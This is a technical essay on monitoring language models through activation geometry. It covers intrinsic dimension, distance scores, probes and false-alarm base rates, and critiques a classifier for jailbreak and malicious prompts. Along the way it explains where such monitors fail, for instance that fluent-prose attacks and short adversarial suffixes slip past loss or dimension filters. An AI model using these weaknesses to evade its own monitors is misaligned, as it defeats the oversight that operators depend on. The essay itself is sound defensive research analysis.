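# Using a language model's internal activation geometry to flag unusual inputs for human review

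## What is measured inside the model, and what an alarm has to achieve

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. As it processes a prompt, it turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which the software running the model can copy and use in calculations. Activation monitoring uses these copies, while the model is in service, to decide which inputs deserve a closer look. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), the safety systems around deployed models increasingly include small classifiers that use activations to flag conditions such as harmful requests or deceptive intent.

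A simpler proposal omits the classifier. It summarises the geometry of the model's activations with a few statistics that take little compute, and sends prompts with unusual geometry to a person for review. Whether this works depends on what the statistics track and how many ordinary prompts they flag.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the token itself and the tokens before it, so the vector for "bank" is different after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan,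 Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses four models in its main experiments, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. In each of these models, a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces about 33,000 activations, or 134 million numbers.

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. The activations of all the tokens in one prompt at one layer form a cloud of such points, called the token cloud. The cloud can be flat or round, tight or spread out, and near the clouds of other prompts or far from them. Each of the 32 layers has its own cloud, so computing a statistic on each cloud gives a profile of 32 numbers for the prompt.

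The clouds exist before the model writes anything. Serving systems run a model in two phases. In the prefill phase, all prompt tokens pass through every layer in parallel, and the first output token cannot appear until this is finished (*From Tokens to Layers*, 2025). In the decode phase, the model produces its answer one token at a time. A monitor that reads the prompt's activations can therefore block or reroute a request before the user sees any of the answer.

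An automated system can make better use of this head start than a human reviewer can. Prefill on a short prompt can take a few hundredths of a second, and a person needs far longer to read a case, so either the user waits or the review happens after the answer has been sent.

### Why read the model's own activations

The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the text and judges it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the monitored one. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a monitor that reads them adds only its own computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving in computation at six orders of magnitude compared with language-model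 monitors of similar accuracy. That figure excludes the monitored model's own run, which is fair for a company that already serves the model.

Copying the activations out also takes little time or memory. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for eight requests at once. The copy used 4 to 41 mebibytes of memory, depending on the length of the text. These figures exclude any computation on the copy.

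The amount of extra computation depends on the monitor. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by one fixed vector, which takes very little. Estimating intrinsic dimension requires distances between tokens, and 1,024 tokens make about 520,000 pairs at each layer. By a rough count, comparing all pairs at all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model adds a little under 1% to the arithmetic the model does on the prompt. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so the share is larger for long documents.

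Simple probes may also improve accuracy when used alongside text classifiers. *Activation Monitoring* compared the two and found that their errors were uncorrelated. If this holds in general, running both will catch cases that either one alone would miss. However, a probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers renting the model through an interface usually lack, and each probe works for only one model.

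### Three kinds of signal

The main example of a statistic that needs no labels is intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a cloud of points really varies. Beads on a tangled thread have an intrinsic dimension of one, because distance along the thread is enough to tell them apart, even though fixing each bead's position in a room takes three coordinates. Viswanathan and colleagues found values on the order of ten for the token clouds of single prompts, in a space of 4,096 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports a similar gap for clouds built from the last token of each of 10,000 texts. In every model tested, the intrinsic dimension was orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates.

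Estimating the number takes only the prompt itself, because the estimators use the distances between each token and its nearest neighbours. Viswanathan and colleagues consider the estimates reliable for prompts of about 500 tokens or more, which rules out many everyday chat messages. An alarm also requires a sample of normal traffic, so that somebody can decide which values count as unusual.

**Distances from a reference set.** Here the operator collects normal prompts, records where their activations lie, and scores each new prompt by how far away it falls. This requires no examples of bad prompts. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For a point $x$, a reference mean $\mu$ and a reference covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the reference set varies in each direction, it is

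$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In two dimensions, suppose the reference points centre on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and no correlation. The point (10, 0) is 10 units from the centre but has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is ordinary. The point (0, 5) is only 5 units from the centre but has a Mahalanobis distance of 5, which is very unusual.

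Correlation also affects the score. If both axes have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the reference points cluster around the rising diagonal. The point (2, 2) then scores about 2.1 and (2, −2) scores about 8.9, although each coordinate is equally far from its average in both points.

Many detectors of this type average all the token vectors of a prompt into one point before measuring the distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how averaging loses information. Normal sequences have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while foreign sequences have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No token of a foreign sequence is near a normal token, yet both kinds of sequence average to roughly (0, 0), so the distance between averages cannot separate them.

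A **trained probe** is a small classifier that engineers fit to activations with labelled examples. A simple version averages the token vectors into $\bar{x}$ and computes $\sigma(w\cdot\bar{x}+b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues built are trained to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. They read layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-4o wrote their training prompts. Unlike the other two signals, a probe requires someone to name the danger in advance and find examples of it.

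These categories overlap. For example, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a classifier on profiles of intrinsic dimensions to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, and it was 90 to 95% accurate in their main test. This is evidence that the geometry carries information, but because the classifier was trained with labels, it is not evidence that an unusual intrinsic dimension alone indicates a malicious prompt.

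### Atypical, wrong and harmful

An atypical input is one unlike the reference set. The literature calls such inputs out-of-distribution, which can mislead readers because a prompt can be unusual for a service but familiar to the model behind it. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) uses the sense that matters for a monitor, in which an input differs from the deployment reference, whether or not similar text appeared in the model's training data. For example, a question in Faroese about opening hours is atypical for an English-language bank's help desk, but it is harmless, and the model may well answer it correctly.

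A user who asks in plain English when a minor historical figure was born may get a confident, fluent and false date, even though the question is typical and harmless. A request can also be harmful without being odd or difficult. Kramár and colleagues use "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an example of a cyber attack prompt, SQL injection being a common way of breaking into databases. The sentence is short and grammatical, it resembles thousands of ordinary programming questions, and a capable model could answer it accurately. Kramár and colleagues' test data also contain harmless questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked.

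A further quantity belongs here because it is easy to mistake for the model's error rate. Surprisal, or per-prompt loss, measures how badly the model predicted the prompt itself. For a prompt of $N$ tokens it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half contributes 0.69, and a token at one in a hundred contributes 4.6. The sum runs over the user's words and contains nothing about the answer. A column of random serial numbers has high surprisal even if the user only wants to know how many there are. A smoothly written question with a false premise has low surprisal and may well lead the model astray.

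*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) already treated wrong answers and foreign inputs as separate but related problems. Foreign inputs cause errors, which is the best reason for a monitor to look for them. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe, and they cite a summariser trained on BBC articles that often returned "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

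The relation is too loose for one target to substitute for another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance methods detect unusual internal features and uncertainty methods detect uncertainty between labels, but neither detects whether an input comes from a different source. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an airplane with full confidence, and a photograph that shows several objects makes a classifier uncertain even when it comes from the same collection as the training data. In their language example, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own data. An alarm based on the model's uncertainty scores, set to pass 95% of familiar inputs, also passed more than 92% of the inputs from two foreign datasets.

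*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defends equating harmful with atypical. It argues that adversarial prompts must depart from the patterns of natural language to work, so a system that models safe text well enough can flag everything else. Its detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, and scores very well on a range of benchmarks for toxic and adversarial text. The detector takes its vectors from three separate text-embedding models rather than the monitored model, so it gives up part of the saving described above. The premise that harmful prompts are atypical is plausible for gibberish strings that break a model's safety training, but much less plausible for the SQL question.

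The test design also favours the detector. The safe examples come from collections of instructions to chatbots and the harmful ones from other datasets, some of them made up of social media posts, so a detector can do well by telling the sources apart. When Saghir drew hateful and ordinary messages from the same collection and matched them for length, a distance score ranked the hateful messages as slightly more normal than the ordinary ones.

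### From a score to an alarm

A deployed monitor consists of a score, a rule for combining scores across tokens or messages, and a threshold above which it raises a flag. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of cases needing review that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases not needing review that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

To evaluate a score without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen case that needs review scores higher than a randomly chosen case that does not, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score ranks cases backwards. In a comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.733 from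 plain distance to the mean of the safe texts and 0.944 from the Mahalanobis distance, which shows how much the scaling can matter.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm, because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, including impractical ones. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor in the same comparison caught 55%.

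Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high once the cases of interest are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and 1,000 of them need review. A monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 800 of the 1,000. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950 prompts. Of all its flags, 1.6% are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the traffic needs review, the share of flags that are right is

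$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The table applies this to the same day's traffic.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |
| 43% (the probe of McKenzie and colleagues) | 1% | 430 | 9,990 | 4.1% |
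| 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of fifty greatly raises the share of flags that are right, while perfect detection barely changes it. The probe's row also shows why results look better in testing than in use. McKenzie and colleagues built their test sets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, and in such a mixture about 98% of the flags at this threshold would be right.

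Axelsson (1999) made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, of which 20 belong to break-ins. If a detector misses none of them, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are at a rate of 1 in 1,000. He expected that staff who get mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even when they had time to check them all.

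When choosing their threshold, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. They gave a much lower weight to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, since flagging one of those occasionally is acceptable.

The rates also depend on the alarm unit, which is what a reviewer checks in a single review. If the unit is a whole conversation, any message in it can set off the alarm. With 20 messages per conversation and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, the alarm flags about 2% of harmless conversations, assuming the errors are independent.

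False alarms are an even bigger problem for a monitor of atypical inputs, because unusual prompts are common. Suppose that 2% of the million prompts are in languages missing from the reference set. A perfect detector of atypical inputs correctly flags all 20,000 as atypical. If trouble is as frequent among them as elsewhere, only 20 of those prompts need review. Even if all 1,000 of the day's real cases were among them, 95% of the flags would be false alarms.

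## Intrinsic dimension: a prompt's geometry and the model's loss on it

The case for monitoring intrinsic dimension rests largely on the finding that prompts a language model predicts poorly tend to have token clouds of higher dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues found this in four models, offered a partial explanation, and used the same measurement to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. If the relation is reliable, an operator could use the shape of the activations to estimate how unfamiliar a prompt is to the model. But the operator could also compute the model's loss on the prompt directly, so measuring the geometry is worthwhile only if it takes less compute or provides information that the loss doesn't.

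### Estimating dimension from distances

Viswanathan and colleagues mainly use GRIDE (Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator), which needs only the distances between points. Suppose points are spread evenly over a surface of dimension $d$. The number of points within a radius $r$ of any point grows as $r^d$, so the radius must grow by a factor of $2^{1/d}$ to enclose twice as many. That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. In a high-dimensional cloud, a token's second-nearest neighbour is therefore barely farther away than its nearest.

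The simplest version of the estimator uses just those two neighbours. For token $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the distance to its second neighbour divided by the distance to its first. The first neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the sphere that reaches to the second, so the chance that $\mu_i$ exceeds some number $t$ is $t^{-d}$. The value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely is then

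$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \mu_i}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, as *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) sets out. Take five tokens with ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their logarithms add up to 0.423, and 5 divided by 0.423 gives a dimension of about 12. With ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 1.4, the logarithms add up to 2.43 and the estimate is about 2.

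Five tokens are far too few in practice. The standard error of this estimate is roughly $d/\sqrt{n}$, so a true dimension of 10 has an error of about 0.3 at 1,024 tokens and about 1 at 100 tokens. Ordinary texts differ by only a few dimensions, so the larger error on short prompts is a problem.

GRIDE extends the idea to more distant neighbours. Viswanathan and colleagues use the second and the fourth. Three neighbours lie inside the sphere that reaches to the fourth, each equally likely to be anywhere in it, and the second neighbour is the middle one of the three. If $\mu$ now stands for the distance to the fourth neighbour divided by the distance to the second, its probability density works out as

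$$\frac{6d\,(\mu^{d}-1)}{\mu^{3d+1}}$$

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out that no formula gives the best $d$ directly. A computer searches for it instead. If every token's fourth-nearest neighbour were 1.08 times as far away as its second-nearest, the search would return a dimension of 10.7.

Using more distant neighbours makes the estimate less sensitive to noise, but requires the points to be evenly spread over a wider region. Researchers usually try many neighbour orders and pick one from a range where the estimate stays level, as in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026). Viswanathan and colleagues picked an order this way for a single prompt from a scientific paper and used that order for all the others. They also found that in six prompts the density around a typical token was roughly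 constant out to about its twentieth neighbour, which supports their choice.

The absolute estimates are less reliable than comparisons between them. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) applied a similar estimator to 100,000 random points in 300 dimensions and got about 130. The underestimate is much smaller near ten dimensions, but a monitor should still compare scores only if they come from the same estimator and settings.

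### The shuffling test and the correlation with loss

The prompts came from a 10,000-document sample of the Pile, a training collection drawn from 22 sources that include scientific papers, code and web pages. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 2,244 documents that were at least 1,024 tokens long for all four models and cut each to its first 1,024 tokens, so length can't explain any differences between prompts. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, all in versions trained only to predict text, with no later chat training.

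In the first experiment, the researchers cut a prompt into 4 blocks and shuffled them, then repeated this with 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 blocks. With 1,024 blocks, every token moves independently. In the intact prompt, intrinsic dimension rises to a peak in the early to middle layers and then falls. Shuffling raises the peak, and finer shuffling raises it more. Across all 2,244 documents, the fully shuffled prompts also had a higher peak on average than the intact ones.

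A second test replaced words with random unrelated ones without changing the word order. Average dimension rose with the share of words replaced, starting from the smallest step of 10%, and levelled off once that share reached around 40 to 60%. These prompts are closer to what a monitor might receive, because a prompt with one odd word in ten is still partly readable. However, both tests compare a prompt with its own damaged copy, while a live monitor has no clean copy and has to distinguish a damaged prompt from thousands of different ordinary ones.

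Some studies instead take only the last token's activation from each of many texts and measure the dimension of that collection, which is typically around 40, compared with around 10 for the tokens of one prompt. Shuffling lowers the dimension of these collections, the opposite of its effect on a single prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the last tokens of shuffled texts have less meaning in common. Results about collections of texts therefore do not apply to a monitor that scores one prompt at a time.

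In the main experiment, the researchers used 2,244 undamaged prompts and computed, at each layer, the Pearson correlation between the logarithm of a prompt's intrinsic dimension and its surprisal. The correlation was positive in all four models from the early layers onwards, and two other estimators of intrinsic dimension gave the same pattern. For OPT, they also report rank correlations of 0.69 when the dimension is estimated from the two nearest neighbours and 0.73 when it is estimated from the fourth and eighth. Earlier work on collections of texts had found correlations of 0.13 and 0.51 for the same model, depending on the estimator.

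A correlation of 0.7 is strong for two such different quantities, but weak if one is meant to replace the other. If both followed a bell curve and an operator flagged the top 5% of prompts by dimension, only about 40% of the flagged prompts would also be in the top 5% by surprisal. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether the rest are mistakes or prompts that are unusual in a way surprisal misses.

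### Why dimension and loss should move together

Surprisal comes from the model's output, so Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link at the last layer and work outwards in three steps.

The model turns each token's last-layer activation into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Because this map is linear, it should largely preserve the cloud's dimension. In Llama, the log dimensions of the last layer and the logits had a correlation of 0.98.

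A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The uncertainty of those probabilities is their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when the model is sure of the next token and large when many tokens are about equally likely. The log dimension of the logits and the average entropy over the prompt had a correlation of 0.6. Squaring this shows that a straight-line relation accounts for about 36% of the variation in entropy, so most of it comes from elsewhere.

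Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. On the Pile prompts, the average entropy and the actual surprisal were nearly equal.

This last step holds only when the text behaves roughly as the model expects, and a monitor is meant to catch text that doesn't. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. The entropy is 0.06 nats, but if the second token appears, its surprisal is 4.6 nats. A prompt on which the model is often confident and wrong therefore has low entropy and high loss, and an explanation based on entropy gives no reason to expect its intrinsic dimension to be high.

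### The logarithm in a simplified case

The middle step is the weakest, and Viswanathan and colleagues support it with a calculation for an idealised model. Suppose there are $D$ possible next tokens, and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. By symmetry, each token contributes the same amount to the expected entropy, so the total is $D$ times the average of $-p\ln p$ for one token. The probability $p$ of that token has the density $(D-1)(1-p)^{D-2}$. Integrating $-p\ln p$ against this density gives $\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1D\right)$, and multiplying by $D$ gives

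$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1D = \sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac1k - 1 \approx \ln D - 0.42$$

For $D = 10$ the sum is 1.93, the same uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. For $D = 20$ it is 2.60. Each further doubling adds a little under 0.7, which is the logarithm of 2. (Strictly, ten probabilities that must sum to 1 have only nine free directions. Counting dimensions that way raises the first figure to 2.02 and leaves the logarithmic growth intact.)

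Real logits do not behave like this. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, its logits lie on a curved surface of unknown shape, and its probabilities are not spread evenly. Viswanathan and colleagues say that a general proof for realistic logits is still an open problem.

No proof can link intrinsic dimension to entropy for every possible set of logits. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) give counterexamples in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*. The simplest is to multiply every activation by the same number. The ratios between distances stay the same, and so does the estimated dimension, but the entropy can change a lot. For example, multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by five lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.04. They conclude that any correlation in practice comes from how training shapes a network, not from mathematical necessity. Such a correlation may well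 be real, but it has to be measured again for each new model.

The three steps concern only the last layer, so the early layers need a further argument. Viswanathan and colleagues note that a prompt's dimension at the inner layers has a correlation above 0.6 with its dimension at the last layer. This suggests a link between early-layer dimension and loss but does not guarantee one, because two quantities that each have a correlation of 0.6 with a third can still have a slightly negative correlation with each other.

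One of the researchers' results also fits poorly with the idea that dimension reflects uncertainty. They used the tuned lens, a method that trains a small translator for each layer to turn its activations into a provisional guess at the next token. If the idea is right, dimension should rise with the entropy of these guesses. It does in GPT-2 from the early layers and in Pythia from the middle layers. But in Llama the correlation is about −0.5 around layer 20, which the researchers leave for future work. Dimension at that layer still rises with the final loss, so something other than the layer's own uncertainty must connect dimension to loss.

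### The malicious-prompt classifier

Viswanathan and colleagues next asked whether they could use the profile of dimensions across Llama's layers to identify malicious prompts before the model answers. They used three public datasets, which they call Malicious, Jailbreak and Attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. They kept prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens and took 3,000 harmful and 3,000 benign examples. They trained a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the dimensions across layers, on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the other 20%.

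They compared it with two safety classifiers that are themselves language models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, and with a second logistic regression that used tuned-lens entropy at each layer. The accuracies were:

| Dataset | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 | Tuned-lens entropy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 58% | 64% | 96% | 94% |
| Jailbreak | 52% | 53% | 65% | 92% |
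| Attack | 67% | 80% | 98% | 90% |

The comparison with the safety classifiers is uneven because the logistic regressions were trained on examples from the same dataset as the test, while Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were used without further training. Llama Guard also sorts prompts by the kind of policy they violate, which is a different task from recognising a jailbreak by its form. Tuned-lens entropy is the fair comparison in the table, and it performs better on two of the three datasets.

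The original source of the Attack dataset contains only attacks, so the researchers took the benign examples from the Pile. A classifier can therefore score well on this dataset by telling documents from chatbot prompts, without learning anything about malice. In each of the other two datasets, both classes come from the same collection, though they may still have been written or gathered differently.

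All the tests also used equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. If the errors at 94% accuracy are split evenly between the two classes, the false-alarm rate is 6%, which is far too high for traffic in which attacks are rare. Accuracy alone doesn't show what the detection rate would be at a lower false-alarm rate.

A second set of results covers shorter prompts. The table below puts them next to the main results.

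| Dataset | Method | 100–200 tokens | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | 500–600 | Main test (500–1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Dimension | 79% | 85% | 87% | 91% | 97% | 94% |
| Malicious | Entropy | 97% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 96% |
| Jailbreak | Dimension | 60% | 68% | 59% | 68% | – | 92% |
| Jailbreak | Entropy | 94% | 93% | 88% | 98% | – | 65% |
| Attack | Dimension | 89% | 89% | 89% | 88% | 97% | 90% |
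| Attack | Entropy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 88% | 98% |

The Jailbreak results are hard to reconcile. On shorter prompts, dimension is 59 to 68% accurate and entropy 88 to 98%. In the main test, dimension rises to 92% and entropy falls to 65%. Longer prompts should improve the dimension estimate, but there is no obvious reason for the entropy classifier to do so much worse. The figures would be consistent if the two main-test results had been swapped by mistake. In that case, entropy would beat dimension on all three datasets in the main test, and dimension would fall short of its claimed 90 to 95% accuracy on one of them. The paper does not mention the discrepancy, so the 92% is best left out of any argument for the method.

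Below 500 tokens, entropy outperforms intrinsic dimension in every comparison. On prompts of 100 to 200 tokens in the Malicious dataset, dimension misclassifies about one in five and entropy about one in thirty.

Two further results are more favourable. Viswanathan and colleagues trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on the others, using only the layers up to the fifteenth, and report that it transferred well, especially from the Malicious and Attack datasets. This makes it unlikely that the classifier relies on a quirk of one dataset, but it may still rely on a quirk common to many jailbreaks. For example, long jailbreaks often take the form of role-play, and fiction has an unusually high intrinsic dimension even when it is harmless. Viswanathan and colleagues also found that accuracy on the Attack dataset passed about 85% by the middle layers, so a monitor could in principle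 stop a request halfway through the model's first pass.

### Computing the loss directly

The main objection is that the operator can compute surprisal directly from the prompt's tokens and the probabilities the model gave them. There seems little point in estimating it from intrinsic dimension, which has a correlation of only about 0.7 with it.

Engineers have already tried filtering prompts by loss. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published an automated attack that adds a gibberish-looking string of tokens to a forbidden request, making the model more likely to comply. Several groups responded with perplexity filters, which reject a prompt when its perplexity, the exponential of its surprisal, is above a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas, in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), found that these strings had extremely high perplexity, but that a threshold alone raised too many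 false alarms on ordinary prompts. To reduce the false alarms, they trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. This kind of filter does little to detect attacks written in normal prose, because fluent text has ordinary perplexity. To the extent that intrinsic dimension is a proxy for loss, it has the same weakness.

Loss also has the advantage of giving a value for every token, while GRIDE gives one dimension estimate for the whole cloud. Suppose someone adds a 20-token string with an average surprisal of 10 to a 1,000-token prompt with an average of 2.5. The average for the whole prompt rises only to 2.65, which no threshold would catch. A filter that measures loss over short windows would find the string and could show a reviewer where it is. The 20 tokens would barely change GRIDE's estimate.

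Saving compute is a better reason to use geometry than it first appears, because calculating the loss takes a little extra computation. To start its answer, a model needs next-token probabilities only at the last token of the prompt. The loss requires them at every token, and at each one the model must multiply an activation by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token.

The following estimate counts additions and multiplications for a model with the shape of Llama 3 8B. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) lists that model with 7.8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Attention, in which tokens draw on earlier tokens, adds operations, whose number grows with the square of the prompt's length. Computing the distance between two tokens takes about 8,200 operations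 at each layer.

| Operations | 1,024 tokens | Share of forward pass | 100,000 tokens | Share of forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 100% | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 100% |
| All pairwise distances, 32 layers | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.8% | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 31% |
| Loss at every prompt token | 1.1 × 10¹² | 7% | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5% |
| Tuned-lens entropy, 32 layers | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 219% | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 83% |

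At 1,024 tokens, measuring the geometry of every layer takes about an eighth as much arithmetic as computing the loss. The two take the same amount at roughly 8,000 tokens, and beyond that the loss takes less. Computing the distances never takes more than about half as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because attention also compares every pair of tokens. But a table of all distances at 100,000 tokens would fill 40 gigabytes for a single layer, so the software would have to process it in pieces.

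An operator can avoid most of this computation by measuring one layer, which reduces the arithmetic for 100,000 tokens to about 1% of that in the forward pass. Measuring a random sample of the tokens also works, but it changes the spacing between neighbours, so the reference set must be built in the same way. The compute estimate excludes the nearest-neighbour search and data movement, both of which can take longer than the arithmetic on real hardware.

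Entropy at every layer was the stronger signal for short prompts, but for a 1,024-token prompt, computing it with the tuned lens takes more than twice the arithmetic of running the model. Intrinsic dimension gives a similar kind of profile with less than a hundredth of that arithmetic. A baseline using only the final loss, or the loss and the prompt's length, would need even less. Viswanathan and colleagues do not report this baseline, but if it reached 95% on the same datasets, there would be little reason to measure geometry.

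They describe dimension and entropy as complementary, but they score the two separately. To show that the two are complementary, a classifier using both sets of features would have to do better than one using either alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a related study, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It tests whether hidden states predict that a model's answer will be correct. Answer length and the model's confidence already predict this fairly well. When the baseline also included question difficulty, the hidden states added little across different questions early in the reasoning, though they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

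Some evidence suggests that geometry carries information beyond the model's loss. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) uses another measure of dimension and reports three stages of training that do not show up in perplexity. It also links differences between models on knowledge-heavy texts to hallucination, the production of false statements. These results compare models and training stages, so they support the general idea that geometry is informative more than they support using it to flag single prompts.

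### Evidence from newer models

Pedashenko and colleagues ran the closest study to a replication and got a different result from the original study. They studied about 173,000 texts of at least 150 tokens, written by people and by language models. Their main estimator is based on the shortest network of lines that connects all the points, and they applied it to the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024. Dimension rose with a text's total loss, but it was only weakly related to loss divided by text length, which is the surprisal used here. They describe dimension and surprisal as essentially uncorrelated.

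Differences in prompt length cannot explain the earlier result, because every prompt in that study had 1,024 tokens. The studies also differ in estimator, model and texts. Pedashenko's group discarded texts with a dimension below 2 or above 18, and removing extremes usually weakens a correlation. Many of their texts were short, which adds noise. Each result could be right for its own setting. An operator with a different model and different traffic would therefore need to check the correlation before relying on it.

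If dimension does not track loss, it might be more useful, since it would give the operator information that loss doesn't. Pedashenko and colleagues found that dimension reflects genre in large part. Scientific texts had an average dimension of about 8, encyclopedic and news texts 8 to 9, and opinion, forum posts and fiction 9 to 10.5. The order was nearly the same across three models. Varied vocabulary raises the dimension and repetition lowers it. An alarm for high dimension would therefore flag many short stories for review.

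They also disguised texts by swapping a fifth of the letters for lookalike characters, a common trick for getting past keyword filters. This raised the median dimension in Gemma from 8.7 to 9.5, still within the normal range for informal writing. Scrambling the inner letters of each word raised it to 11.2, but ordinary articles written for advanced readers averaged 12.5. Extreme values were more informative, since text that repeated in a loop had a very low dimension and disconnected fragments had a very high one. Dimension therefore seems well suited to the narrower task of detecting broken text.

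*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that intrinsic dimension is related to loss. It tests six models, including Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, on pairs of sentence sets that differ in one grammatical feature, such as whether clauses are joined by "and" or nested with "that". In every model, the harder set had higher surprisal, and it generally had higher intrinsic dimension as well. The difference in dimension depended on the layer, and for sentences with a clause inserted in the middle, it reversed in the later layers of four models. The study measured dimension across the last-token activations of many sentences, so it doesn't test whether a single prompt's dimension predicts the model's loss on that prompt.

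Chat training raises a different problem, because *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that it makes a model's entropy depend on whose text the model is reading and in what role. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 per token on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text without chat formatting. It was also more certain when reading its own answers than other models' answers to the same questions. The version without chat training showed no such difference.

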